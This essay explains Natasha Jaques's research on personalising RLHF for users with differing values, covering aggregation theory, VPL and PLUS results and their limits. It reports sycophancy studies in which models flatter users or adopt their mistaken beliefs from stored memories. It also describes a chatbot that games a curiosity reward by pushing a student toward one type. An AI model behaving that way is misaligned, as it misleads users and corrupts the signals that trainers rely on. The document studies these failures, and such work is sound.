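# Natasha Jaques on aligning AI with people who hold different values

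## What does Jaques object to in training AI on one set of preferences?

Natasha Jaques is a computer scientist who studies how AI systems learn from people and from one another. She is an assistant professor at the University of Washington and a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to *Natasha Jaques*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that chose her as an early-career fellow in 2025. She studied computer science and psychology at the University of Regina, then earned a master's degree at the University of British Columbia and a PhD at MIT. She has also worked at UC Berkeley and Google Brain. In January 2024 she started the Social Reinforcement Learning lab at the University of Washington.

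Jaques objects that companies train chatbots on a single blend of human preferences, which fails people who disagree with it. Part of her lab's work grows out of this objection. She wants models to personalise more, adapting their behaviour to what they infer about each user. The wider aim is called pluralistic alignment, which means aligning AI with people whose values and preferences differ, without treating those differences as noise.

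Jaques helped to develop some of the methods she now criticises. In an interview with the podcast TalkRL around the start of 2023, she described tuning small pre-trained models in 2016 to generate music and drug-like molecules. Training on data alone produced unremarkable molecules, while training only for a score produced long carbon chains that scored well but were useless as drugs. She and her co-authors combined the two approaches by using reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training towards a numerical reward) to pursue the score, while penalising the model for drifting from what it had learned from the data. OpenAI's later method for chatbots includes the same kind of penalty.

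Jaques applied the idea to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). The model earned reward when the person typing sounded happy and lost it when they sounded confused or frustrated, so nobody had to stop and rate anything. It overdid this, and Jaques told TalkRL that it became "the most Canadian dialogue agent you could train", meaning polite, cheerful and rather repetitive. Unlike OpenAI's system, the 2019 system had no separate model to predict what people will like. Jaques granted that such a model seems to scale well, but she objects to what goes into it.

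### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two steps. First, raters choose which output they prefer in each pair, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an output. Second, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot until its outputs score highly on the reward model, usually with a penalty for drift like the one described above.

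The first step needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, it gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's reward is higher by 1, A's chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, 95%. To fit the model, developers search for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

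The formula doesn't account for who made each choice. Suppose raters pick A over B in 70% of comparisons. They might all be alike, each picking A seven times out of ten because the call is close, or 70% of them might always pick A while 30% always pick B. The fitted rewards are the same in both cases, but A is a sensible answer for anyone in the first case and the wrong answer for 30% of people in the second.

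### Who gets to decide

Jaques's first objection is about who gets to decide what is appropriate for a model to say, and it would apply even if the statistics worked perfectly. In UW News' *Q&A* (December 2024), she said that companies traditionally train a small set of raters to answer much as the company's own researchers would. Those researchers therefore set the standard for a model that reaches 100 million people a month (her figure at the time). She called it "a little scary" that the people making these decisions work at "a handful of corporations" and have no training in policy or sociology.

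The same complaint appears in more academic language in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), a paper from her lab on which Jaques is one of two senior authors. Poddar, Wan and colleagues write that RLHF aligns models with human preferences, then ask "whose preferences?" They answer that a small set of AI researchers curates the values, and add that the field has a "concerning lack of diversity". The paper's method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), infers a vector for each user from a few comparisons and conditions the reward model on that vector.

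Jaques had discussed raters earlier, in the TalkRL interview, when she described two OpenAI papers on training models to summarise text. The first attempt had not worked very well, and she recalled that the follow-up attributed its success partly to recruiting raters who would agree with the researchers and keeping them aligned through a shared Slack group. At the time she was explaining why the method worked. By the end of 2024 she was citing the same practice as evidence that a few researchers set the values. Both readings seem right to me. Raters who agree with one another give cleaner data, partly because their data leaves out disagreement.

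[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "Both readings hold up: raters who agree with one another give cleaner data, and part of the cleanness comes from leaving the disagreement out."]

Jaques does not oppose human feedback. She told UW News that models trained on the internet pick up its older attitudes, including racism and sexism, and that RLHF is "the only technique we really have to address biases". Without the researchers' judgement, models would therefore keep the attitudes they learned from the internet. GeekWire, which repeated her "handful of corporations" remark that month, also quoted her as encouraged by the field's "receptiveness". A large and representative panel of raters would largely meet her first objection but would not address her second.

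### One reward for people who want opposite things

The second objection is statistical. A single reward function gives each output one score, so it cannot represent two people who rank the same outputs in opposite orders. Poddar and colleagues give the example of one group of users who like detailed answers and another who like short ones. A single BTL model fitted to both groups rates the two kinds of answer as equally good, although hardly anyone in the data is indifferent. In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a later paper from Jaques's lab, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) say that a single reward model assumes everyone has the same preferences.

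Poddar and colleagues say their argument is about differences between the "potentially rational" preferences of different raters and of the people who end up using the system. Someone who wants short answers, for example, is not making a mistake that more data would correct. This is separate from the familiar worry that people choose erratically. BTL already allows for erratic choices, since it treats every choice as a weighted coin toss.

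A small example shows the harm this can do. Ten people use a system that can give answer A or answer B. Seven gain 1 point from A compared with B, the other three lose 10, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. BTL fits P(A over B) = 0.7, which means a reward gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Unless a drift penalty prevents it, the second step of RLHF then trains the system to give everyone A.

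| What the system gives | Seven who prefer A | Three who prefer B | Total, compared with B for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to everyone | +7 | −30 | −23 |
| Each person's own choice | +7 | 0 | +7 |

RLHF scores 30 points below personal answers. A better rule for choosing one answer would pick B and recover 23 of those points, and only personalisation can recover the other 7. Most of the loss here therefore comes from bad aggregation (combining many people's preferences into one decision), so someone could accept everything in the table and still prefer to fix the aggregation. Jaques's remedy has the advantage of needing less information, because the system only has to know which answer each person prefers, not by how much.

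These comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If the three dissenters each stood to lose a tenth of a point instead of 10, the raters' choices and the fitted rewards would be the same, but A would now be the best single answer to give everyone, 6.7 points ahead of B. More generally, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people always pick what they prefer, no amount of comparison data guarantees that a learner can rank outputs by their average value to the population.

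The example Jaques used with UW News also comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues' paper. A college-admissions chatbot learns from its users, most of whom come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about financial aid. It learns to leave the subject out, so the few students who badly need the information never see it. The case is hypothetical but has the same structure as the table. Giving more weight to strong preferences helps the poorer students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Jaques's retelling leaves out this warning.

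### What noisy choices reveal

Real people are less consistent than the ten above, and this helps preserve some information about how strong their preferences are, because people waver more when their preferences are weak. If each person chooses by the BTL formula, with their own points as the rewards, the seven who gain 1 point from A pick it 73% of the time, and the three who lose 10 almost never pick it. Across the group, P(A over B) falls from 0.7 to about 0.51 and the reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to about 0.05, so A still wins, but narrowly.

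The strength of a preference shows up in the data only up to a point. Someone who stands to lose 10 points already chooses B nearly every time, so raising the loss to 100 changes almost nothing. But if everyone's choices are ten times noisier, P(A over B) drops to about 0.45 and B wins, which is the right result for a system that must give everyone the same answer.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, turn this into a theorem. They describe the fitted reward as belonging to a "mythical" user and ask how badly real users fare when a model serves that user. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case. Let utilities run from 0 to 1, and let β measure how closely choices follow them. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

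(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

on some population. With 10 points as the full range of utility, the first noisy version of the example has β = 10 and a floor of about 5. The noisier version has β = 1 and a floor of about 1.08.

For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least roughly β, about twice the minimum possible, and it can grow exponentially if the model has to stay close to its pre-trained starting point. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum with or without that constraint. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average. RLHF therefore causes only part of the distortion, and the rest comes from relying on comparisons for information.

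Even a perfect single policy can serve users less well than one that adapts to them. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the simplest case: two equally common types of user and two answers, each worth 1 to one type and 0 to the other. Any fixed mix of answers yields an average of 1/2, while giving each type its preferred answer yields 1. They also tested a method that adapts to known groups, using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person. Distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. The gain depends on knowing something useful about the user, and they prove that adapting to uninformative context cannot improve on the worst-case floor.

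### RLHF as an election

With two answers, RLHF on consistent choices amounts to majority rule. For more than two, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that BTL training with hidden context ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects raters' choices but never reaches the reward model, such as who the rater is. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

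Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three to two, for an average win rate of 60%. B loses to A but beats C unanimously, so it averages 70% and gets the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failing of Borda, which can pass over the option that beats every other. The result also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If C is removed from the comparisons, A wins. Whoever picks the outputs for raters to compare therefore has some influence over the result, so the statistical method raises the question of authority again.

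*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that a type of model can fit every individual and still fail to fit the population, and the same five raters are an example. A beats B, and B always beats C, so any BTL rewards that match those two results must have A beating C almost every time. In the data A beats C only 60% of the time, so no set of three rewards reproduces all three results.

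Siththaranjan and colleagues point out another known weakness of Borda, which is that raters can gain by misreporting what they prefer. But they also show that a single BTL reward model ranks outputs by average utility, apart from some unusual distributions, if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output. The case of seven mild supporters and three fierce opponents doesn't meet that condition. The comparison with elections has limits too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's caution that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot has a vast range of possible outputs and the model changes as the data comes in.

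### Can averaging fail everyone?

In the cases so far, the single answer has always benefited somebody, but Jaques sometimes argues that it can fail everyone. The abstract for her July 2025 invited talk at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Personalization and pluralistic alignment of LLMs via reinforcement learning fine-tuning*, says that averaging over diverse users "can lead to poor performance for all users". She gave UW News the example of a robot in a maze. Some users want it to go to the top right and others to the bottom right, so it learns to go to the middle, which is "just wrong for everybody". The abstract of the VPL paper is more cautious and refers to poor performance for "individual subgroups", though its introduction reports policies that satisfied none of the competing preferences.

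A voting rule can send a robot to the middle when users are split evenly between two goals. In a tall, narrow maze, users might compare four places: the two goals, the midpoint between them and the starting point. If they always pick the place nearer their own goal, everyone prefers the midpoint to the start, and it gets half the vote against each goal, for an average win rate of two-thirds. Each goal averages one-half. The midpoint therefore gets the highest reward, so the robot goes there and nobody gets what they wanted, whereas a coin toss between the goals would have satisfied half of them.

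Suppose instead that users give no credit for getting close, and choose at random between any two places that are not their goal. Each goal then scores two-thirds, the midpoint falls to one-third, and the robot heads for one of the goals. Averaging fails every user in the first version because the comparisons favor nearer places, while the task counts only reaching the goal as success. The VPL experiments also include something like the second version. In a task where a robot arm had to put a box in one of two places, the standard method picked a place at random.

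The claim fails when the compromise is a decent outcome in itself. Suppose one group wants 100-word answers, another wants 300-word answers, and each group's annoyance is the square of the distance from its ideal, measured in hundreds of words. A 200-word answer gives each group an annoyance of 1, while giving one group its ideal length gives the other an annoyance of 4. The 200-word answer serves neither group badly, though there is still a case for personalisation because answers tailored to each group would annoy no one.

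Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public set of comparisons in which some human raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then checked how often each model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The model trained only on harmlessness data did so 3.7% of the time, the one trained only on helpfulness data 52.4%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the combined model scored 68.2% and the helpfulness-only model 72.6%. The combined model was therefore slightly less helpful than the model trained only on helpfulness, but much less safe than the one trained only on harmlessness.

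## How do her methods learn from people who disagree, and how well do they work?

To serve people who disagree, a reward model needs some information about the user. Jaques and her co-authors have tried supplying it through a vector of numbers, a short written summary, and a chatbot that learns about the user as they talk. Each method addresses a weakness of the one before. The methods work well with simulated users but much less well with real ones.

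### A vector for each user

VPL infers a vector, called z, for each user, so it needs comparisons grouped by person, whereas ordinary RLHF can pool everyone's comparisons anonymously. VPL needs no other personal information, and Poddar and colleagues note that developers can easily get these groupings when raters answer in batches.

An encoder takes a few of one person's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a vector z. The distribution is wide when the comparisons leave z very uncertain. The reward model takes z as an extra input, so the reward for an output s changes from r(s) to r(s, z). The BTL formula stays the same, but two users with different vectors can get opposite rankings of the same two answers.

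During training, the encoder receives some of a user's comparisons and the reward model has to predict another choice by that user. If the user chose A over B, training tries to maximise

E[log P(A over B | z)] − KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first term is higher when the prediction is better. The second penalizes the encoder's distribution, q, according to how far it moves from a prior, p, the distribution the system assumes before it has any comparisons. This discourages the encoder from giving every person a precise but arbitrary code.

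Comparisons give little information about how strong a preference is, so the rewards for different values of z ended up on very different scales, which makes it hard to train one system for everybody. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each raw reward with the average probability that this user would prefer the output to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. This is the average win rate from Borda count, but calculated from one user's predicted choices, so other users' preferences can't override theirs.

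A new user has to answer some questions before VPL can adapt to them. Each question asks the user to compare two options, and the system picks the pairs whose answers should reveal most about z, which rules out pairs that everyone ranks the same way. In a simulated robot task, VPL performed as well with these questions as with twice as many randomly chosen ones.

### The 2024 results

In the simulated maze, VPL reached users' preferred goals about as reliably as a system that was given those goals in advance. It also beat the unpersonalised methods in a household task with 100 simulated users, who each ranked five places to put a bowl.

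The language experiments tested whether the reward model could predict users' choices, but didn't use it to train a chatbot. Most used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI grader scores responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Poddar and colleagues simulated two users, one who always picks the more helpful response and one who always picks the more honest. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices and BTL 49.8%. With four users, one for each quality, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.

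BTL scored 49.8%, but it was bound to score about 50% because the researchers had removed every pair on which the two users agreed. On the remaining pairs, any prediction that ignores the user is right for one of them and wrong for the other. The experiment shows that VPL can tell two such users apart, but it doesn't measure how often real users disagree like this.

VPL still beat the older methods when the researchers flipped a quarter of the answers it used to identify each user. When they flipped half, the answers carried no information and VPL did about as well as BTL. On data from a single type of user, VPL scored 77.2% and BTL 77.0%, so personalisation did not hurt performance even when it wasn't needed.

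### A summary instead of a vector

The VPL paper reported that VPL could compress a user's preferences into a vector without hurting the reward model. Jaques was less confident by July 2025, when she wrote in her ICML abstract that it can be challenging to compress a lot of text this way "without losing performance". Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS) replaces the vector with a written summary, usually under 50 words, that the user can read and correct.

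A language model writes the summary from the user's past conversations, and the reward model takes it as an input when scoring new responses. Nam and colleagues don't give the summariser any model summaries to copy. They train it by reinforcement learning, and its reward for each finished summary is

log P(chosen response over rejected response | summary)

The summariser scores about −0.11 if its summary leads the reward model to give the user's actual choice a 90% chance, and −0.69 if the prediction stays at 50%. Training alternates between the two models, so the summariser learns to write summaries the reward model can use, while the reward model gets better at predicting choices from them.

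One test uses simulated users who prefer to talk about either cats or dogs. An untrained summariser described one user as liking short, factual information, which may be true but doesn't help choose between a cat answer and a dog answer. The trained summariser wrote that the user wanted to hear about cats and not dogs. Better writing alone doesn't solve the problem. On the two-user UltraFeedback task, summaries from GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, gave 59.3% accuracy, while those from a small trained summariser gave about 70% with the same size of reward model.

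PLUS can also learn from ordinary conversations. VPL needs pairs of chosen and rejected responses, which chatbot users rarely provide. When Nam and colleagues removed the rejected responses, PLUS's accuracy on the two-user task fell only from 69.4% to 68.3%.

They also reran VPL and BTL. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly, with a small model (Qwen-0.5B) as the reward model throughout. In the last column, the reward model received a direct statement of the user's preferences. For PRISM, a dataset of real people, this statement consisted of the users' own ratings of what they care about.

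| Test | BTL | VPL | PLUS | Preferences given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, two qualities | 58.1 | 58.4 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| UltraFeedback, four qualities | 53.5 | 54.2 | 62.1 | 70.6 |
| Cats and dogs | 44.2 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Unseen pets | 49.5 | 44.8 | 93.7 | 100 |
| PRISM, known users | 59.8 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 62.6 |
| PRISM, new users | 62.9 | 59.1 | 59.7 | 62.3 |

VPL's lead over BTL on the two-user task shrank from 25 points in 2024 to almost nothing in the rerun. A faulty reimplementation is unlikely, since the rerun used the original code and Jaques is an author of both papers. Nam and colleagues suspect that compressing a user's history into a fixed-length vector loses too much information, but the test conditions had also changed. In 2024 VPL had eight answers per user, drawn from a fixed pool of 100 questions, so the encoder could learn what each answer revealed. The rerun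 gave it two to four past examples, and the conversations varied between training and testing. BTL's 58.1% also suggests a less evenly balanced test set. The rerun shows that VPL is fragile, but it doesn't settle whether the vector caused the drop.

The unseen-pets test is the best evidence for using written summaries. Nam and colleagues trained the models on cat and dog lovers, then tested them on people who preferred birds or rabbits. VPL did no better than chance, while PLUS scored 93.7%. However, an untrained summariser reached 85.8%, and both figures have a margin of error of about 10 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a written summary, while reinforcement learning seems to add a smaller and less certain amount.

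### Learning about a new user

VPL and PLUS both need some history with the user. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Jaques co-authored, describes a way to train a chatbot to learn about the user during the conversation. Normally the chatbot would get one reward at the end, which does little to show which early questions were useful. The curiosity reward adds feedback after every turn.

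The training uses four language models. The chatbot talks to a simulated user, and a reward model scores the whole conversation at the end. During the conversation, a "user model" estimates the probability that the user belongs to each of several types. In a simple version, if a student learns best through stories and the chatbot's question raises the probability of that type from 50% to 90%, the chatbot earns a reward of 0.4 for that turn. Some versions of this reward have a mathematical form that leaves the best possible strategy unchanged, so they should only make that strategy easier to find.

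In one task the chatbot acted as a health adviser and had to recommend the exercise strategy that suited the user's hidden profile. Wan and colleagues report a success rate of 54% before reinforcement learning, 68.5% after ordinary multi-turn RLHF and up to 87.5% with the curiosity reward. They think the chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF memorised links between superficial details and strategies, and that these links didn't carry over to new users.

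They also ran tests on a teaching task and had Gemini compare pairs of conversations. Every version that rewarded accuracy about the student's type improved personalisation. Most made the conversations somewhat worse, but one also beat the ordinary method on quality.

Rewarding the chatbot for reducing the user model's uncertainty, without checking whether the user model was right, worked badly because the chatbot could earn the reward by making a student look like one particular type. In one case, a student asked for stories and the chatbot teacher insisted on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and avoid it by rewarding accuracy about the student's true type. That works in a simulation, where the developers assign the types. To train on real people, they would need another way to learn each person's preferences.

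In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, an abstract for another talk, Jaques describes the aim as teaching models "how to learn about the user" and says this greatly improves generalisation to new users. So far the evidence comes from new simulated users.

### Results with real people

PRISM is the most demanding test of Jaques's methods so far. It contains conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with about 20 language models. Each person had up to six conversations, some on topics they picked and others about values or controversial subjects, and chose among the models' responses. They also filled in a survey about what they want from a chatbot.

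Nam and colleagues trained on 1,000 of these people and tested how well the reward models predicted choices in a conversation held out of training. PLUS scored 62.9%, VPL 60.4% and BTL 59.8%. The test set had about 1,000 comparisons, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 3 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning, which estimates how much opinions vary but doesn't adapt to individuals, scored 61.8%, ahead of VPL.

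For 308 new users the order reversed, with BTL scoring 62.9% and distributional preference learning 65.3%, compared with 59.7% for PLUS and 59.1% for VPL. Nam and colleagues suggest that the unpersonalised models did well by predicting what the majority would choose, and that PRISM is too small for such a varied group. Their abstract lists "robust performance with new users" among PLUS's strengths, which is consistent with the pets test but not with these results.

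The abstract also reports that GPT-4o's responses written with a PLUS summary of the user beat its default responses in 72% of comparisons. The users never saw these responses, and a reward model picked the winners based on the users' survey answers. When Nam and colleagues tested a reward model of this kind on new users' real choices, it was right only 62.3% of the time, slightly less often than BTL. So the 72% is weak evidence that people would prefer the personalised responses.

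The summaries may also have helped for reasons unrelated to personalisation. One published summary describes a user who prefers detailed, balanced responses, and another describes a user who wants detailed, factual answers with clear explanations, which plenty of people would like. Giving GPT-4o another user's summary would show how much of the gain depends on matching the summary to the user.

In a better test, GPT-4 models had to predict which response a PRISM user had chosen. For new users, a PLUS summary written by a smaller model raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%. GPT-4.1, the stronger model, scored 74.35% with or without the summary.

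### Tests by other groups

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested VPL on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, questions that seemed suited to personalisation, and pairs on which AI judges disagreed. VPL scored about 58% on PRISM with both sizes of model they tried, the best of three existing personalised methods. On Chatbot Arena it scored 55% to 57%.

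An ordinary BTL model did better on both datasets, scoring 62% to 64% on PRISM and 68% to 69% on Chatbot Arena for the same two model sizes. The comparison somewhat favours BTL, because Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered data, which includes users with too few comparisons for personalisation. But a developer would have that data too, and could reasonably prefer the simpler method.

*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports VPL ahead of BTL on PRISM, at about 58% to 57%. Its VPL figures, including the margins of error, match those of Ryan and colleagues to the second decimal place, so they are probably not from a new run. Its BTL score, however, is 5 to 7 points lower than theirs. Whether VPL beats BTL, the unpersonalised method, therefore seems to depend heavily on how well BTL is trained. Zhang and colleagues' own method scored 60.2% with the smaller model and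 58.5% with the larger, so newer techniques don't score much higher than VPL.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) calls the evidence for personalised alignment "mixed" and cites work in which unpersonalised methods often match or beat personalised ones. Kang's theory offers one possible reason. It assumes that users judge responses on the same features but weight those features differently. Efficient learning then requires the weights to vary enough to cover every feature that could change which response is best. For instance, if nobody in the data cares whether a reply respects religious custom, the system can't learn from their choices to recognise replies that do. VPL's reward model is more flexible than the one in Kang's proof, so the theorem doesn't apply exactly, but VPL would have the same problem.

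### Are these disagreements about values?

Poddar and colleagues motivate their work with moral and cultural differences, such as those between collectivist and individualist societies, but none of their experiments includes such a disagreement. Their simulated users differ over pets, where a robot should put things, and which of an AI grader's scores matters most. Honesty is a moral value, but the "honest" user in UltraFeedback is only a rule for picking the response with the higher honesty score. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to create synthetic data because realistic data from diverse users didn't exist at scale.

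PRISM comes closer, since its users discussed subjects such as abortion and religion. But PLUS instructs its summariser to ignore the topics of particular conversations, and mentions verbosity, diversity and fluency as ways people differ. The published summaries mostly describe style. One user who "prefers detailed, balanced responses" asked whether Jesus is the Son of God. GPT-4o's default response explained that Christians believe so. The personalised response added that Jews and Muslims don't. That may suit the user better, but it reflects a preference for balance and reveals nothing about the user's religion.

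Ryan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped the descriptions their own method produced for Chatbot Arena users. The largest groups were about analytical depth (93 descriptions) and structured information (82), while only eight were about social and environmental concerns. People may use that site mainly for questions where values hardly matter.

In the most promising result on contested subjects, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting known PRISM users' choices in controversial conversations rose from 52.2% to 73% with PLUS summaries. GPT-4.1 improved less, from 69.1% to 72.3%. But it is hard to tell what the models had learned about the users because, as Ryan and colleagues point out, a comparison doesn't show whether someone chose a response for its content or its presentation. A person who prefers one answer about abortion may share its moral outlook or may just like its tone.

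## When should a model stop adapting to its user?

Even a model that had learned its user's values perfectly would sometimes need to disregard them. The fullest statement on this that Jaques has co-authored is "Social Impact", a short appendix to the VPL paper. In it, Poddar and colleagues assume that some differences between users reflect "divergent but equally valid perspectives" on which moral or cultural values a model should follow. They say a model should respect both collectivist and individualist values by recognising and adapting to those of its user.

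The word "some" in this assumption allows for preferences that are mistaken, cruel or dangerous, so accepting the assumption doesn't mean treating all values as equally good. Poddar and colleagues accept that a personalised model could become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear even when it is untrue or against their interests. It could also side with "adversarial users", who want it to do something harmful. They ask, "At what point should the LLM embrace a more universal set of values?" and leave the question open.

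Jaques was similarly cautious four months later, when UW News asked her whether the method might reproduce people's biases and lead them away from facts. She replied that "you might not want to personalize every type of information" and that catering to the individual "may not be the best way" to handle differences in values.

### How could a system find the limit?

Poddar and colleagues first suggest using VPL's estimates of how users vary to identify rare behaviour. But rarity is a poor guide to danger. Suppose that among 1,000 users, one wants help with something harmful, 20 hold unusual but harmless values, and the system flags all 21. Those 20 are the kind of minority that VPL is supposed to serve. The dangerous user could also avoid being flagged by answering the system's questions the way most people would. And some preferences that can be harmful to indulge, such as a taste for flattery,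 may be too common to flag.

Their second idea is to look for responses that users disagree about. VPL puts everyone's rewards on the same scale, so a developer can compare what different kinds of user would think of the same response. This would probably pick out answers about abortion, but also answers about cats and dogs, where personalisation does no harm. A dispute over whether vaccines cause autism could also look the same in the data as one over whether adults should live near their parents. Only the first has a correct answer, but the system can't learn that from comparisons alone.

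The third suggestion is that a designer list the topics on which the model should not personalise. Poddar and colleagues take this from Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write down principles for a model to follow. A list could easily deal with vaccines, but it gives authority back to the developers whose power Jaques objects to. They would have less power than they do now, since they would only decide where personalisation stops, but someone would still have to write the "universal" answer for each listed topic. Public procedures for drawing up the list might make this arrangement more acceptable.

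A list of topics is also rather crude. A patient may reasonably want a gentle explanation of a drug, but the correct dose doesn't depend on what the patient would like to hear. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) suggest a more useful division. They say it may be reasonable to assume that people share preferences about factuality and safety, but that assuming shared preferences about other things can silence minorities.

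The VPL paper adds in its conclusion that a model could stop or refuse to answer when it can't reduce its uncertainty about what the user prefers. That might block some attempts to exploit conflicting preferences, but the model would also refuse people whose answers fit no familiar pattern, which would again disadvantage minorities.

### Does personalisation make models more sycophantic?

Experiments since 2025 mostly find that it does, though the size of the effect varies a lot between models. The experiments test chatbots that receive a profile or stored memories in their prompt, a setup closer to PLUS than to VPL.

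The most realistic of these experiments used conversations from 38 students at US colleges, who each sent the study's chatbot an average of 90 queries over two weeks. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, turned each student's conversations into a memory profile, then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. They took the conflicts from Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

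| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with memory profile | Change with full conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |

GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either kind of context. Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic when given the full conversations but not when given the profiles. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the user.

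Agreeing with a user is often right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and sent them to 14 models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the result. The increase was almost the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims. Because the messages were designed to invite agreement, these figures measure how sensitive the models are to a profile, not how often real users get bad answers.

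How a system stores what it knows about a user also affects how often it adopts the user's mistakes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated users who expressed a mistaken belief in one conversation and later asked a related question. They counted how often a model that had been right without any context switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when given the whole earlier conversation, but 41.2% when given notes made by Mem0, a commercial memory system. On science and medical questions, it switched 1.1% of the time with the whole conversation and 3.5% with the notes.

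Bensal and colleagues think the notes did harm because they recorded the user's misconception but left out the assistant's correction. When they replaced the notes with prose summaries that covered both speakers, switching on the moral questions fell to 12.8%, and performance on a separate test of factual recall improved slightly. This is encouraging for PLUS, although its training rewards a summary for keeping a correction only if the correction helps predict the user's choices.

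The moral questions come from a collection that excludes controversial norms, so a "wrong" answer is one that most of the people who helped build the collection would reject. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it treats a user as mistaken if their culture rejects one of those norms. The VPL appendix leaves that kind of judgement open.

Developers could try to hide memories that aren't relevant. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on cases where memories tend to produce sycophancy. Without filtering, the median failure rate across 18 models was 97%, but the researchers had searched for cases that provoke failure, and a model failed if any of its three answers was bad. Giving models only the memories most similar to the question cut average sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but raised failures to use a helpful memory from 20% to 97%. A second filter,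 which used a language model to choose the memories, barely reduced sycophancy.

Personalised reward models could add to the problem, because they learn from what users choose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at Chatbot Arena conversations in which the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter. Users preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 23 percentage points. In a dataset built to capture diverse values across five countries, people preferred the less agreeable response slightly more often. VPL or PLUS could learn which users like validation and give them more of it. This prediction is based on how the methods work, and these experiments don't test it.

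On political subjects, it is hard even to define failure. Jain and colleagues asked the students in their study to rate short explanations of policies on ten topics, written with and without access to the students' conversations. When the model had correctly inferred a student's politics, its explanations moved towards the student's views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Jain and colleagues call this "perspective sycophancy", but they accept that when it becomes excessive is a normative question. According to the VPL appendix, models should recognise and adapt to a user's values, which is much the same behaviour. The prompts only asked for one policy the government could adopt, so there was no correct answer to hide. The worry is more that someone who always gets suggestions that suit their politics may rarely come across the alternatives.

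### Privacy and editable summaries

A system that adapts to people's values has to store something about those values. In the PLUS paper's ethics statement, Nam and colleagues say that any personalised reward model may end up using private data to tell users apart, and they recommend that developers consider removing sensitive information before training. This is good advice for a model that learns whether someone likes short answers. It is harder to apply to a model meant to respect moral and cultural differences, because religion and politics are among the most sensitive facts about a person and also among the most useful for predicting their values.

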